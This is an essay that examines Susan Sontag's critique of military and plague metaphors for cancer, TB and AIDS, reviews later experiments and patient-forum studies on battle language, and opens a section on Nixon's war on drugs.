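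She makes two good objections to these studies. The first is that they lacked a comparison group, and she suspected that several hundred people without cancer would report much the same troubles. The second is that Victorian doctors had blamed cancer on too much feeling and activity, while Americans of the 1970s blamed it on too little. Herbert Snow, a London surgeon who saw mostly poor patients, recorded in 1883 that 103 of 140 women with breast cancer had a history of mental trouble, hard work or some other strain. If each period finds its own typical complaints in its cancer patients, those complaints probably do little to explain cancer.

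Sontag thought the theory that feelings cause cancer also harmed patients. It implied that they had brought on the disease and could get rid of it by an effort of will. She argued that this blamed the sick, weakened their understanding of the available treatments and steered them away from those treatments. She notes that the writer Katherine Mansfield, dying of TB, decided that she must heal her "Self" before her body could recover. Mansfield's husband, John Middleton Murry, wrote that she resolved to give up treatment.

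Reich's theory is about repression, and a person could believe it without calling cancer an enemy. Sontag connects it to military language by arguing that portraying a disease as a demonic enemy makes it shameful as well as deadly, and that the shame spreads to the people who have it. According to Kirkus Reviews, she called the move from demonizing an illness to blaming the patient "an inevitable one" in her later book. This is the weakest step in her argument, because people demonize other things, such as earthquakes and sharks, without blaming the victims.

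### Invasion and counterattack

Sontag then turns to the military vocabulary of cancer medicine. Cancer cells are "invasive" and "colonize" distant parts of the body, and the body's "defenses" are rarely strong enough to stop them. Radiotherapy "bombards" the patient. Chemotherapy resembles chemical warfare and partly came from it, since the first generation of cancer drugs were nitrogen mustards, close chemical relatives of mustard gas.

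Sontag argues that military language changes what doctors and patients will accept. If the body is under attack, the only treatment is a counterattack, and nearly any damage seems justified if it might save the patient's life. She compares this with the American claim in Vietnam to have destroyed a village in order to save it. She also contrasts the "avowedly brutal" treatment of cancer with the gentler treatment of TB, for which doctors had prescribed rest, good food and cheerful surroundings.

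Biology explains much of the contrast between the gentle treatment of TB and the harsh treatment of cancer. Nineteenth-century doctors had no drug against TB, so they could offer little but rest. Cancer cells are the patient's own cells gone wrong, so it is hard to poison them without poisoning healthy ones, whether or not doctors use military metaphors. The metaphor could still matter at the margin, for instance when a patient with little chance of benefit is deciding whether to have another round of chemotherapy, because stopping can feel like surrender. Sontag does not separate the cases where the drugs were harsh because nothing gentler worked from those where doctors went on too long.

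She also thought war talk distorted the public's picture of progress. Officials kept announcing that victory was close, while many specialists sounded like tired officers in a colonial war that nobody could win. She considered both wrong, because treatment had improved since 1970. Her record on prevention is mixed. She complained that the National Cancer Act aimed only at a cure and ignored industrial pollution, and critics of the budget still make a version of this objection. But she also dismissed the claim that diet and smoking accounted for 75% of cancer deaths as a "numbers game". That figure was crude, but the fall in smoking has since prevented more cancer deaths than anything else.

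### Calling something else a cancer

Sontag also discusses metaphors that describe politics as illness, rather than illness as war. When Machiavelli compared disorder in a state to consumption, he meant that rulers should catch trouble early, while they could still cure it. Hobbes, too, used disease to argue that rulers could prevent civil disorder by reason. Sontag argues that after the French Revolution, political writers increasingly chose loathsome, fatal diseases, which one attacks rather than manages.

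Sontag considers cancer the worst of these metaphors. "To describe a phenomenon as a cancer is an incitement to violence," she writes, because it implies that the thing is wholly evil, will kill if left alone and justifies severe measures. Nazi speakers in the 1930s, talking about Jews, said that to treat a cancer one must cut out much of the healthy tissue around it. In August 1976 an officer of the Lebanese forces besieging Tal Zaatar, a Palestinian refugee camp, called it a cancer in the Lebanese body. Sontag also faults herself for writing during the Vietnam War that the white race was "the cancer of human history".

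Her own sentence is some evidence against the strong form of the claim, since nobody seems to have acted on it. When John Dean warned Nixon of a cancer close to the presidency, he was urging him to deal with the Watergate scandal before it grew. The Nazis did not need a metaphor to hate Jews, and that hatred could have produced both the speeches and the murders. A more cautious claim is easier to defend. People who already want to destroy a group can use the word "cancer" to make killing bystanders sound like good surgery, and that may sway followers who would otherwise hesitate.

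### AIDS as invader and as plague

Ten years later a new disease, acquired immune deficiency syndrome (AIDS), had brought the old metaphors back. AIDS is caused by the human immunodeficiency virus (HIV) and was then nearly always fatal. In *AIDS and Its Metaphors* (1989), Sontag argued that people understood it as both an invader and a plague. According to a summary of the book at NYU, the invader, an image already familiar from cancer, enters the body and destroys it from within. The plague is a punishment for wrongdoing.

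The New York Review of Books printed Sontag's history of the plague metaphor. In plague stories, the disease usually comes from somewhere else. When syphilis spread through Europe in the 1490s, the English called it the French pox, the Parisians called it the German disease and the Florentines blamed Naples. Many people described AIDS the same way, as a disease that had travelled from Africa to Haiti and then to the United States and Europe. Sontag saw racism in some of that speculation and pointed out that Europeans had carried smallpox and other diseases to the Americas and Australia, with far worse results.

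She also asked why some epidemics count as plagues and others do not. The influenza of 1918–19 killed more people than the First World War, yet people did not treat it as a judgment on the dead. Polio mostly struck children, whom people considered innocent. AIDS spread through sex, so preachers could say about it what earlier preachers had said about syphilis. Jerry Falwell, an American evangelist, called it God's judgment on society. AIDS, unlike cancer, shamed people as members of a group as well as individually. Sontag thought the official term "risk group", though more polite, also revived the old idea of a tainted community.

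People who tested positive for HIV were seen as ill while they still felt well. For many, this brought "a social death that precedes the physical one", in a line from the book quoted by Serendip Studio. Sontag also thought that guilt and shame could kill by delaying people from seeking treatment, according to Publishers Weekly's *Illness as Metaphor and AIDS and Its Metaphors*.

By this time she had softened her position on metaphor in general and accepted that some metaphors for illness distort less than others, but the military one was the one she most wanted to see retired. *Illness and War* (Manzione, 2025), an essay on rereading Sontag after COVID-19, opens with her closing lines, which include "The body is not a battlefield" and the advice to give the military metaphor "back to the war-makers". Her reasons, given in the same lines, are that the sick are neither unavoidable casualties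 nor the enemy, and that medicine has no licence to fight back "by any means whatever".

Paris Institute's *Remembering Outrage*, an essay on Sontag's AIDS book from the COVID-19 years, argues that a virus suits the image of an invader better than a tumour does, because a virus comes from outside while a tumour grows from the patient's own cells. The essay concludes that defeat by a virus looks even more like a humiliation. One could add that calling a virus an enemy is also dangerous in practice, because infected people can pass it on and are then easy to see as the enemy's helpers.

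### What a historian could check

Sontag makes claims about history, harm to patients and politics, and each kind of claim needs different evidence. The historical claims are the easiest to check, because old letters, obituaries and hospital records show how people talked about a disease.

In *Who's Afraid of Susan Sontag?* (2001), the historian of medicine Barbara Clow argued that Sontag had exaggerated the silence and shame around cancer, and that cultural images of a disease are a poor guide to how people who had it behaved. The Women's Field Army fits Clow's view, since its volunteers were discussing cancer in public forty years before Sontag wrote. But it could also be read as evidence for Sontag, because the need for such a campaign suggests that people were reluctant to talk about cancer.

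Other critics doubted her account of TB. Jack Coulehan, a physician who reviewed *Illness as Metaphor* for the same NYU database (Coulehan 1997), pointed out that the urban poor died of TB in large numbers, and he did not believe that anyone had thought them exceptionally refined. Dan Jacobson, in a 1978 review that EBSCO summarises, rejected the idea of a Romantic cult of illness and objected to comparing what poets and novelists wrote about TB with what recent writers said about cancer. Sontag had foreseen some of this and insisted that the cult of TB went well beyond poets and opera librettists. But nearly all her witnesses were writers, composers or their friends, and a factory worker's family might have described the disease differently.

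Her prediction has fared better. Some 25 years into the AIDS epidemic, The American Scholar's *The Ordinariness of AIDS* found that doctors no longer lied to cancer patients about the diagnosis, people no longer whispered the word, and fewer blamed the sick for their tumours. Treatment for AIDS had also come, perhaps sooner than anyone in the 1980s would have guessed. Yet obituaries still describe battles with cancer, and campaigners still talk of victory. Since secrecy and blame declined so much while the military language continued, that language was probably not what mainly sustained them.

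Her theory of where metaphors come from has a related problem. She says they gather around diseases that nobody understands, but she also dates the wide use of military language in medicine to the 1880s, when scientists identified bacteria as agents of disease. So the language spread because doctors had begun to understand infection and had found something to attack. People still speak of fighting infections that a week of antibiotics will cure. Better medicine may remove the mystery from a disease, as it did with TB, without removing the war language.

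### Whether the language harms the sick

Coulehan's most serious complaint was that Sontag shows that people think about illness in metaphors, but not that this hurts the sick or holds back research. He is largely right about the 1978 book. Its most concrete case is Mansfield, who was acting on a belief about the soul at a time when no drug could have cured her. Sontag's observations of fellow patients during her own treatment are some evidence, but she could not see how those patients would have fared if everyone around them had spoken plainly.

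Researchers could test her claim about delay by asking newly diagnosed patients how ashamed they felt and how long they waited after the first symptom, then checking whether the most ashamed waited longest. They would also need to show that war language causes the shame. For some patients, war language could even shorten the delay, since the Field Army used uniforms and talk of trench warfare to urge women to see a doctor sooner. Hauser and Schwarz, and later Hendricks and colleagues, ran experiments on how battle language affects people's thinking about cancer, which is the sort of evidence Coulehan found missing.

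Sontag's political claims are the hardest to settle. An experiment can compare readers who see a social problem called a cancer with readers who see it called a grave problem, but a mild shift in questionnaire answers is very different from violence. The closest existing test, Thibodeau and Boroditsky's work on crime, gives little support to her fears about disease imagery. Readers who saw crime called a virus were, if anything, more in favor of schools and jobs than those who saw it called a beast. But that work didn't test cancer, and Sontag thought the choice of disease mattered a great deal. For the worst cases, such as the Nazi speeches, there is only the historical record, which documents the words and the killing together but can't establish what would have happened without the words.

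### Can anyone do without metaphor?

Many reviewers thought Sontag was asking for something impossible. Coulehan argued that people find meaning in their lives through metaphor, and that nobody can think about being ill without it, even if one can describe a disease without it. Sontag's own book opens with a metaphor, calling illness a kingdom to which everyone holds a passport they would prefer not to use.

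*Partisan Review* (1979) proposed a different remedy: continually exposing metaphors as metaphors and answering them with others. It also read the "war on cancer" as a defence against the unknown, since people who could cure cancer would describe the treatment in simple medical terms and would not need a war. *The Spectator* (1989) agreed that people needed counter-metaphors. Sontag had praised the renaming of leprosy as Hansen's disease for making the disease less dramatic, and *The Spectator* replied that naming a disease after a scientist is also a metaphor, about ownership and the power of science. But it credited her with exposing the link between military language and fear of foreigners.

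The objection refutes the 1978 book's sentence about resisting metaphor, but it hardly affects her 1989 position, because someone can accept that every description of AIDS will contain some metaphor and still want to be rid of the military one. A harder question is what happens to the old metaphor when critics discuss it. *Painful Words on AIDS* (1989), a reader's letter printed in the *Los Angeles Times* in March 1989, objected to the pain that phrases such as "epitome of evil" in the newspaper's review of her book had caused readers with HIV. The review had used or quoted those phrases while discussing a book written to discourage that way of thinking.

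Some people with AIDS wanted fighting language. ACT UP, the protest group that formed in New York in 1987, chanted "Fight back, fight AIDS". Its main opponents were slow officials and drug companies that charged high prices, and unlike a virus, they could hear the chant and change what they were doing. Sontag's argument has less force against this kind of language, in which sick people do the fighting and their opponents can give way.

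### "Shock and kill"

In 2016, *Healing Without Waging War*, by the bioethicist Jing-Bao Nie and colleagues in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, brought the argument to HIV research. Drugs can suppress HIV for decades, but some infected cells keep a dormant copy of the virus that the drugs do not affect. One strategy for a cure, which researchers call "shock and kill", is to reactivate this dormant virus so that the infected cells die or the immune system can destroy them.

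Nie and colleagues considered such military language unfortunate and unnecessary. They suggested that researchers could either give the existing terms less aggressive meanings or replace them with peaceful ones. They favoured the image of a journey, which they thought would make sense across cultures.

The journal published replies alongside the article. In one, the philosopher Heidi Malm extended the complaint to cancer, arguing that military metaphors contribute to overdiagnosis and overtreatment, in which doctors find and treat tumours that would never have done harm. Researchers can measure this version of Sontag's point about brutal treatment, because trials can count unnecessary operations. Another reply cited psychologists' experiments on metaphor, including Hauser and Schwarz's, and so shifted the dispute from what the words ought to mean to how they affect readers.

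The case against "shock and kill" is weaker than the case against telling a patient to fight. The phrase describes what the treatment is meant to do to cells, and virologists use it most. It does not seem to have stopped researchers from trying other ideas, since some now pursue the opposite strategy, "block and lock", which would keep the virus dormant permanently. The phrase could do more harm on a consent form. Volunteers in cure studies may have to stop drugs that are keeping them well, and "kill" might suggest a better chance of a cure than early trials can offer.

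### SARS and the war on terror

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a lung disease caused by a coronavirus, spread from China to more than two dozen countries in 2003. The Believer's *The Language Plague* observed that news reports used the same metaphors for SARS, Ebola and West Nile virus, although the diseases are unrelated, and traced this to the habit Sontag had criticised. In Singapore, SARS infected 238 people and killed 33. The government confined contacts of the sick to their homes, checked on them by camera and fitted electronic tags to some who broke the rules.

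A 2006 academic argument used the Singapore outbreak to link the war on disease with the war on terror that the United States had declared in 2001. Both concern a hidden threat that crosses borders among ordinary travellers, and both give governments reasons to watch people who may have done nothing wrong. Politicians also call terrorism a cancer or a virus, and call viruses killers and invaders. A public used to one kind of surveillance might accept the other more easily. This would be a political harm of the sort Sontag feared, although it would fall on healthy citizens as well as the sick.

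The outbreak alone can't show that the metaphor was responsible for Singapore's measures. SARS had no vaccine or proven drug, so isolating patients and quarantining their contacts was the standard response, and Toronto also quarantined thousands of people. Singapore's government had also been strict with its citizens long before 2003. Better evidence would come from what happened afterwards. If officials stopped using the cameras and tags when the disease was gone, the war on SARS was a temporary emergency, but if they kept them to watch other people, the link with the war on terror would be much harder to dismiss.

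## Experiments on battle language about cancer, and patients' own use of it

Susan Sontag had no way to measure whether war talk hurts people, as her critics pointed out. In the 2010s psychologists began to test its effects, using the same design as the crime experiments. Most of their participants were healthy, so the results mainly show how the public responds to talk of fighting cancer. Meanwhile, linguists have studied patients by reading what they write to each other, unprompted by researchers.

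### An enemy uprising in the colon

Health campaigners often assume that people who see cancer as an enemy will do more to protect themselves. David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz, a psychologist at the University of Southern California, suspected that this depends on the kind of protection. They published three experiments in *The war on prevention* (2014), and Hauser reprinted them in full in his doctoral dissertation, *Meaning and the Situated Mind* (2017).

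Hauser and Schwarz started from a list of eleven recommendations by two cancer research charities. Six ask for self-limiting behaviour, which means limiting or avoiding something to prevent a disease. These cover tobacco, alcohol, red and processed meat, salt, sugary drinks and fattening food, and dietary supplements. Only three ask for something more active, such as daily exercise. Hauser and Schwarz argued that people associate fighting an enemy with strength and aggression, and that turning down a second drink doesn't feel strong or aggressive.

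As a check, they searched a large collection of American English. The odds of "inhibit" appearing near "attack" were one-twentieth of the odds of it appearing near "prevent". This is weak support, because "inhibit" and "prevent" mean nearly the same thing and often occur together in scientific prose. Real wars have also involved plenty of restraint, such as food rationing, so the proposed mechanism works only if readers picture a soldier in combat rather than a household in wartime.

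In the first experiment, 64 American participants from Mechanical Turk read some background on cancer, including how diet affects the risk. For half of them, the first sentence described the "hostile" growth and "invasive" spread of abnormal cells, and they then listed what they would do "to fight against developing cancer". The other half read the text without those two adjectives and listed what they would do "to reduce your risk of developing cancer". The group given the battle language listed fewer self-limiting behaviours, and the group averages were about two-thirds of a standard deviation apart (Cohen's d = 0.66). It did not make up for this by listing more things to add, such as vegetables or exercise.

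The control wording may explain part of that gap. "Reduce" implies doing less, so the plain question could have reminded people of things to cut down on. The experiment can't separate a harmful effect of "fight" from a helpful effect of "reduce".

The second experiment avoided this problem by changing only the description of the disease. The 313 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, read a short message about colorectal cancer. The plain version said that the disease "involves abnormal cellular growth in the large intestine". The enemy version described "an enemy uprising of" such growth and later used the word "hostile" twice. A third version described "an imbalance of" abnormal growth, to test whether any metaphor would have the same effect. All three versions gave the same statistics, including a 5% lifetime risk for the average American. Participants then rated their intentions from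 1 (do not intend) to 7 (strongly intend).

| Average intention | Enemy | Imbalance | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit heavy drinking, red meat and fatty food | 3.69 | 4.16 | 4.17 |
| Eat fruit, vegetables, fibre and whole grains | 4.92 | 5.33 | 4.89 |
| Have screening tests such as a colonoscopy | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.98 |
| Accept treatment if diagnosed | 5.78 | 5.80 | 5.48 |

Readers of the enemy message were about half a point less willing to limit risky habits than readers of the plain one (d = 0.29, p = .028). The effect is small, and a study of this size had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting it. The enemy wording made no difference to healthy eating. Intentions to have screening were lowest in the enemy group, but the differences between groups could easily be due to chance, so the experiment provides no evidence that enemy wording encourages screening.

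The treatment result is less clear than the usual summary, that enemy language did not raise willingness to have treatment. Readers of the enemy message scored 0.30 higher than readers of the plain one (d ≈ 0.22), an effect nearly as large as the one on limits. The difference across the three groups was not significant (p = .33), and the imbalance message had the same apparent effect, so chance is a reasonable explanation. But the data can't rule out a modest increase. They are also weak evidence on Sontag's worry about brutal treatment, because the researchers averaged willingness to have surgery alone with willingness to add chemotherapy and radiation.

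To explain why the wording affected only intentions to limit, Hauser and Schwarz suggested that metaphors influence people mostly when they are unsure. They pointed out that the average intention to limit was 4.0, the midpoint of the scale. But a sample divided between people who firmly meant to cut down and people who firmly did not would also average 4. Some answers are also hard to interpret, since a vegetarian asked how much she intends to limit red meat could sensibly choose either end of the scale.

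### Describing restraint as part of the fight

If people are less willing to restrain themselves because restraint does not look like fighting, then presenting it as part of the fight should help. In the third experiment, 176 undergraduates at the University of Michigan read one of the same three messages, and the researchers also varied how they introduced the habits. Some students read only that heavy drinking, red meat and fatty food were linked to a higher risk of cancer. Others also read either that these habits "weakened the body's ability to fight colorectal cancer" or that they impaired the body's ability to restore balance.

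Among students who had read the enemy message, those who saw the habits described as weakening the body's fight were more willing to limit them than those who got the plain introduction (d = 0.66, p = .070). Their intentions almost exactly matched those of students who had read no metaphor at all, so consistent fighting language only brought people back to where plain wording would have left them. A charity that talks about an enemy would have to explain how drinking wine, for example, helps that enemy, and on this evidence it would gain nothing over plain wording by doing so.

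About 60 of the students saw the plain introduction to the habits, so their part of the experiment repeated the second one. The enemy message again lowered intentions to limit, this time with a d of 0.60 that just missed significance (p = .056). Hauser combined the two results and reported a p of .004. (The Z score printed beside it, 4.11, appears to be the sum of the two scores before the final step of the calculation. The finished figure would be about 2.9, which matches the p.)

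The imbalance message lowered the students' intentions by just as much (d = 0.62), although it had not lowered them in the second experiment. This fits the theory poorly, because restoring balance ought to suggest moderation. With about 20 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only very large effects, of around d = 0.9, so the change from the second experiment could be noise. But it is also possible that any odd phrase in a medical message puts some readers off.

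Also unexpectedly, students who had read about imbalance responded about as well to habits described in terms of fighting as to those described in terms of balance. The researchers wondered whether people see fighting enemies as a way to restore balance, and acknowledged that readers can interpret metaphors in ways nobody anticipated.

### Harder treatment, more fatalism, no more vigilance

In a follow-up, *The War on Prevention II*, Hauser and Schwarz (2019) ran four experiments, with 971 Mechanical Turk workers in the final samples, to find out which other implications of battle people apply to cancer. They predicted that battle language would make treatment seem harder, because battles are difficult; make people more fatalistic about prevention, because fighters can surrender; and make them quicker to see a doctor about a suspicious symptom, because sentries keep watch.

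In the first two experiments, participants read about a woman called Susan Eckersby, who was about to discuss with her doctor how to either "treat her cancer" or "fight the cancer that has invaded and attacked her body". In the other two, they read about a man called Joe, for whom every day would be either "a battle against" cancer or "a journey with" it. Participants rated how difficult, gruelling, arduous and exhausting the experience would be. Those who read the battle version gave higher ratings in all four experiments, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. The pooled effect was 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.35.

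Two details of the wording make even this modest effect uncertain. The battle version of Susan's story called her tumour "malignant" and the plain version did not, so battle readers had a medical reason to expect harder treatment. In the Joe experiments, participants rated either his "battle" or his "journey", and a battle sounds harder than a journey whatever one believes about chemotherapy. All the averages were close to 6 out of 7, so most people already expected treatment to be very hard, and they were probably right. Hauser and Schwarz think the small increase might put people off prevention, but nobody has shown that it does.

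The fatalism result may be more serious. Fatalism here means believing that people can't change whether they get cancer because it is fixed in advance. In the third experiment, participants rated ten statements on a five-point scale, including one that people who are meant to get cancer will get it whatever they do. Both groups leaned towards disagreement, but those who had read about Joe's battle averaged 2.53, against 2.24 for those who had read about his journey (p = .018).

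Fatalism matters because other studies, which Hauser and Schwarz cite, have linked it with missed mammograms and cervical smears. But they measured it in only one experiment, and 19% of the battle group quit the survey before reaching the questions, compared with 11% of the journey group. They doubted that the people who quit differed in fatalism, but the uneven dropout is still a concern when the effect is this small. They compared the battle only with a journey, so it's also possible that the journey made people less fatalistic and the battle had no effect.

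The theory did not clearly predict that battle language would increase fatalism. Fighters can surrender, but they can also believe that effort decides the outcome, so a metaphor theorist could have explained a decrease just as easily. When people read the story about Susan, battle language did not change how much control they thought she had over her recovery.

The fourth experiment did not support the vigilance prediction. In it, 200 participants imagined finding a worrying change in a breast or testicle and answered yes or no to statements such as "I would go immediately into denial". By the stricter of two definitions, 33% of those who read battle language would have delayed seeing a doctor, compared with 30% of those who read journey language. By the looser definition, the figures were 59% and 54%. Neither difference was significant. This is disappointing for campaigners, who use fighting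 language largely to get people to act.

Publicity for this research has sometimes gone beyond the results. In USC Dornsife's *Casting cancer as a ‘war’ or ‘battle’ may harm health, study finds*, Schwarz explained the mindset by saying that people bring out the big weapons to beat bad odds: "You don't eat salad." Salad is a poor example, because in the second experiment, people who read about an enemy uprising intended to eat as much fruit and vegetables as people who read the plain message. They were slightly more resistant to giving things up.

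### Joe's battle and Joe's journey

The story about Joe came from earlier work on what people assume a patient feels. Hendricks and Boroditsky (2016), in *Emotional Implications of Metaphor*, gave it to 503 people on Mechanical Turk. One version used "battle", "fight" or "battlefield" six times, and the other used words such as "journey", "road" and "path" in the same places. Participants rated two statements from 1 to 7: that Joe would feel guilty for not having done enough if he did not recover, and that he could make peace with his experience.

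Participants who read the battle story rated the guilt statement 2.87 on average, compared with 2.50 for those who read the journey story (d = 0.24). For making peace, the averages were 5.05 and 5.35 (d = 0.25). Both groups thought the patient much more likely to make peace than to feel guilty, and the battle story led people to expect only slightly more guilt. Participants' sex made a slightly larger difference to the guilt ratings, which averaged 2.88 for men and 2.40 for women, but it did not change the effect of the metaphor.

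Hendricks and Boroditsky also asked participants to write down anything else they imagined about Joe. Battle metaphors appeared in 42% of answers from people who had read the battle story and 18% of answers from people who had read the journey story. Journey metaphors appeared in 17% of answers from journey readers and 5% of answers from battle readers. People were more likely to use a metaphor if they had just read it, and a questionnaire only about Joe's guilt would not have shown this.

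The linguists Elena Semino and Zsófia Demjén then joined the project, and the team published the original experiment with four more in 2018. In one, they tested whether "battle" had only made people avoid the word "peace", by asking half the participants whether Joe could "come to terms" with his situation. Their answers did not differ from those of participants asked about "peace". In another, people who had had cancer, or had a close friend or relative with it, responded to the metaphor as everyone else did. The effect also appeared when the patient was called Jamie and the story did not give the patient's sex. In a version about depression, the effect was in the same direction but not significant (p = .12), though it was also not significantly smaller than the effect for cancer.

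As the team acknowledged, none of these experiments included a version without a metaphor, so they can't show which metaphor was responsible for the differences. Participants were also guessing how a stranger felt, and a patient may feel quite differently. Such guesses matter if friends and relatives act on them.

### "A born fighter"

In *The online use of Violence and Journey metaphors by patients with cancer*, Semino, Demjén and colleagues (2015) examined half a million words that 56 cancer patients wrote on a British online forum between 2007 and 2012. All 56 had described their cancer as terminal or had discussed palliative care. For comparison, they collected about 250,000 words that 307 health professionals, mostly doctors, had written online about terminal illness.

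The researchers read a sample of each collection closely, then used software to search the rest for words with similar meanings, and checked by hand whether each use was metaphorical. Their category of violence metaphors included hammers, killers and time bombs as well as war. Patients used violence metaphors about 1.5 times per 1,000 words, and journey metaphors about as often. Professionals used both significantly less. Some doctors may avoid fighting talk because they know patients can dislike it, but the professionals were also writing about other people's illnesses, so they had less reason to describe what having cancer is like.

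Semino and colleagues then asked whether each metaphor was empowering, meaning that it suggested more control over events, of a kind the patient wanted. Some metaphors clearly did the opposite. One patient wrote, "I feel such a failure that I am not winning this battle", which is almost exactly the guilt that researchers asked about in the experiments. Patients in remission called themselves time bombs. Others described chemotherapy as a battering, which made the treatment the attacker and the patient passive.

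Other patients used the same vocabulary with pride. One reported that her consultants had recognised her as "a born fighter", and another thanked fellow members for restoring her fighting spirit. Members of one thread jokingly gave each other army ranks. Patients also used violence metaphors about the health service, where a reluctant consultant can give way, as the officials ACT UP shouted at could. One described a successful consultation as winning a battle.

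In a random sample of 100 violence metaphors, the team judged 42 potentially empowering, 38 potentially disempowering and 20 neither. Of 100 journey metaphors, it judged 26 potentially empowering and 39 potentially disempowering. Some patients wrote of a road they did not want to be on, or of being passengers with no say in the route. Because the metaphors came from only 56 people, a few frequent writers could have influenced the totals. Still, the results don't support the idea that journey metaphors are kinder to patients than battle metaphors.

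### Why a ban would go too far

British health policy had already changed its language by then. The Cancer Reform Strategy of 2007 repeatedly refers to the patient's cancer journey and never mentions a battle or a war. In 2010 a column in *Oncology Times* put the military metaphor on a list of words and phrases to ban in oncology.

Semino and colleagues partly agreed. They thought policy documents should leave out violence metaphors and doctors should not introduce them. But they opposed a blanket ban, because it would take the metaphor away from patients who draw purpose and companionship from it. They advised clinicians to notice which metaphors a patient uses, question those that seem to make the patient feel defeated, and accept or even adopt those that seem to help.

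The effect of battle language depends on who introduces it. A patient who calls herself a fighter can drop the word when it no longer suits her. This may be harder if her doctors, relatives and favourite charity all call her a fighter, because she may feel that she is letting them down by resting. In a 2002 study cited by Hendricks and Boroditsky, patients thought their clinicians wanted a "fighting spirit" and took this as encouragement to hide their distress. One widely used medical questionnaire sorts patients' attitudes into five types, and fighting spirit is the only positive one.

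*Why we should rethink military metaphors in cancer* (Prado and Gonçalves, 2025) argues that doctors and families enlist patients in a war without asking them. It quotes someone who took years to understand "why it bothered me to be called a ‘warrior’". The article is an opinion piece, and the quotation shows that the harm happens but not how often. The label in the quotation was applied by other people, which is the case where Semino's team also saw the most danger.

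The forum evidence is limited too, because posts can't show whether a battle metaphor strengthens a patient's feelings or only expresses them. A patient who is doing well may call herself a fighter because she already feels strong, and one whose treatment has failed may write of defeat because he already feels defeated. The researchers also could not interview the writers or check their medical condition. They judged each metaphor from the text alone, though a patient who sounds brave in a post may be having a bad week.

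Later work has been mostly descriptive. Hommerberg, Gustafsson and Sandgren (2020), in *Battle, Journey, Imprisonment and Burden*, studied 2.6 million words from the blogs of 27 Swedes with advanced cancer. As the title suggests, patients have metaphors available besides battle and journey, and imprisonment may describe months of hospital treatment better than either. Hulse, Balogun and colleagues (2024), in *I’m still me, I’m still a person*, interviewed 22 women with metastatic breast cancer about the war metaphor and how it affected their experience of the illness.

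*Cancer experience in metaphors*, a review of 30 studies, found that most drew on patients, but that the studies usually did not separate metaphors for the cancer itself from metaphors for other parts of the experience. The difference matters for advice to clinicians, because a woman may hate hearing her own cells called an enemy and still be glad to say she fought for an earlier scan.

### From intentions to habits

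Anyone arguing for dropping enemy language from prevention campaigns has to show that doing so changes what people do. The experiments on limits measured intentions once, minutes after people had read a paragraph. Hauser expected the effect of a single message to be short-lived, but argued that intentions still matter because they predict behaviour, with a correlation of .47 across many studies. If that correlation applied fully here, an effect of d = 0.29 on intentions would become about 0.14 on behaviour. Across a whole population, that could still change the number of drinks considerably, but it would be hard to detect in a campaign.

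He also argued that people encounter the metaphor far more in daily life than in any experiment, since "fight" and "battle" are among the ten verbs that most often appear shortly before "cancer" in American English. That could make the true effect larger. It could also mean that nearly all the participants, even those who read the plain message, already thought of cancer as an enemy, so reading the metaphor once more made little difference. Hauser and Schwarz themselves list this as a reason why a metaphor may fail to show an effect.

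No independent team appears to have published a direct replication of the 2014 experiments. The nearest evidence from other researchers concerns skin cancer. According to Hauser and Schwarz, pamphlets describing the sun as hostile made people more willing to wear sunscreen, especially people who feared hostility. This fits their mechanism reasonably well, since sunscreen is a defense and people give up little to wear it. A sharper test would use the same pamphlet to ask some readers to wear sunscreen and others to stop sunbathing. If Hauser and Schwarz are right, describing the sun as hostile should make readers more willing to wear sunscreen but have little effect on their willingness to stop sunbathing, or even reduce it.

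The best evidence about patients' behaviour favours battle metaphors. *Re-Mission* is a video game in which players shoot at tumours and drop chemotherapy bombs on cancer cells. In a trial that Hendricks and Boroditsky describe, patients aged 13 to 29 who played it regularly kept to their treatment better and knew more about their disease than those who did not. The game also taught them what the drugs do, so the fighting may not have caused the improvement. But taking medicine is an active step against the disease, and *The War on Prevention II* suggests that battle metaphors may motivate patients, who fear cancer and know it well, in a way they do not motivate healthy people.

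Some later coverage dropped that caution. *Cancer as a journey, not a battle* (Hopper, 2025), an interview with Schwarz for his university, introduced the research as showing that a warrior mindset may have a negative effect on patients, although the participants were mostly healthy. Schwarz's answers were more careful and referred to healthy people. He recommended describing prevention as a "healthy journey", which the 2014 experiments had not tested. He also said that battle metaphors seem to motivate people to donate to cancer research. If so, a charity could use them in its appeals to donors and still use plain words in its leaflets about alcohol.

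## The war on drugs: when the enemy became people and the war became literal

On 17 June 1971, six months before he signed the National Cancer Act, Richard Nixon told reporters that drug abuse was America's "public enemy number one" and that defeating it would take "a new, all-out offensive". His campaigns against cancer and drugs used similar vocabulary but developed very differently because drugs, unlike tumours, pass through the hands of growers, smugglers, dealers and users, whom the police can arrest. Since September 2025 the American military has also been killing people whom it accuses of carrying drugs by sea.

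### Where the first money went

In the remarks published as *President Nixon Declares "War" on Drugs* (Nixon, 1971), Nixon used the word "war" only about Vietnam. Much of his offensive was administrative and medical. He wanted a White House office to coordinate the work of nine agencies on treatment, education and research, and he put Jerome Jaffe, a psychiatrist, in charge of it. He also asked Congress for $155 million in new funding, of which $105 million was for treatment and rehabilitation, according to the Richard Nixon Foundation, which defends his record. In his message to Congress that day, *Special Message to the Congress on Drug Abuse Prevention and Control* (Nixon, 1971), he wrote of reclaiming the drug user.

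Nixon gave fuller figures in a statement of January 1972, which the American Presidency Project, an online archive of presidential papers, has reproduced.

| Federal obligations | Fiscal 1969 | Fiscal 1972 | Planned for 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment and rehabilitation | $28.0 million | $189.6 million | $230.2 million |
| Research, education, training and prevention | $17.5 million | $120.5 million | $135.0 million |
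| Law enforcement | $20.2 million | $164.4 million | $229.0 million |

Most of the drug budget went to things other than enforcement, as Nixon's defenders say, but enforcement grew fastest. Its share rose from 31% in 1969 to 35% in 1972 and was planned to reach 39% in 1973, almost matching treatment's.

The turn to treatment also began before the speech. Goldberg (1980), in *The Federal Government's Response to Illicit Drugs, 1969-1978*, a history for the Drug Abuse Council, found that treatment spending first exceeded enforcement spending in fiscal 1971, which was nearly over when Nixon spoke. Treatment kept expanding afterwards. In Jaffe's first eighteen months, the number of federally funded treatment programmes rose from 135 to 394. They had just over 20,000 patients in October 1971 and more than 60,000 by the end of 1972.

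Many of these patients received methadone, a synthetic opioid that stops heroin cravings. Nixon had promised to reduce street crime, which was mostly a matter for the states, and his advisers believed that addicts committed much of it to pay for heroin. A 1970 White House paper called methadone maintenance the government's only economical and effective way of reducing street crime. Nixon could therefore want more clinics, like more police, as a way to reduce crime.

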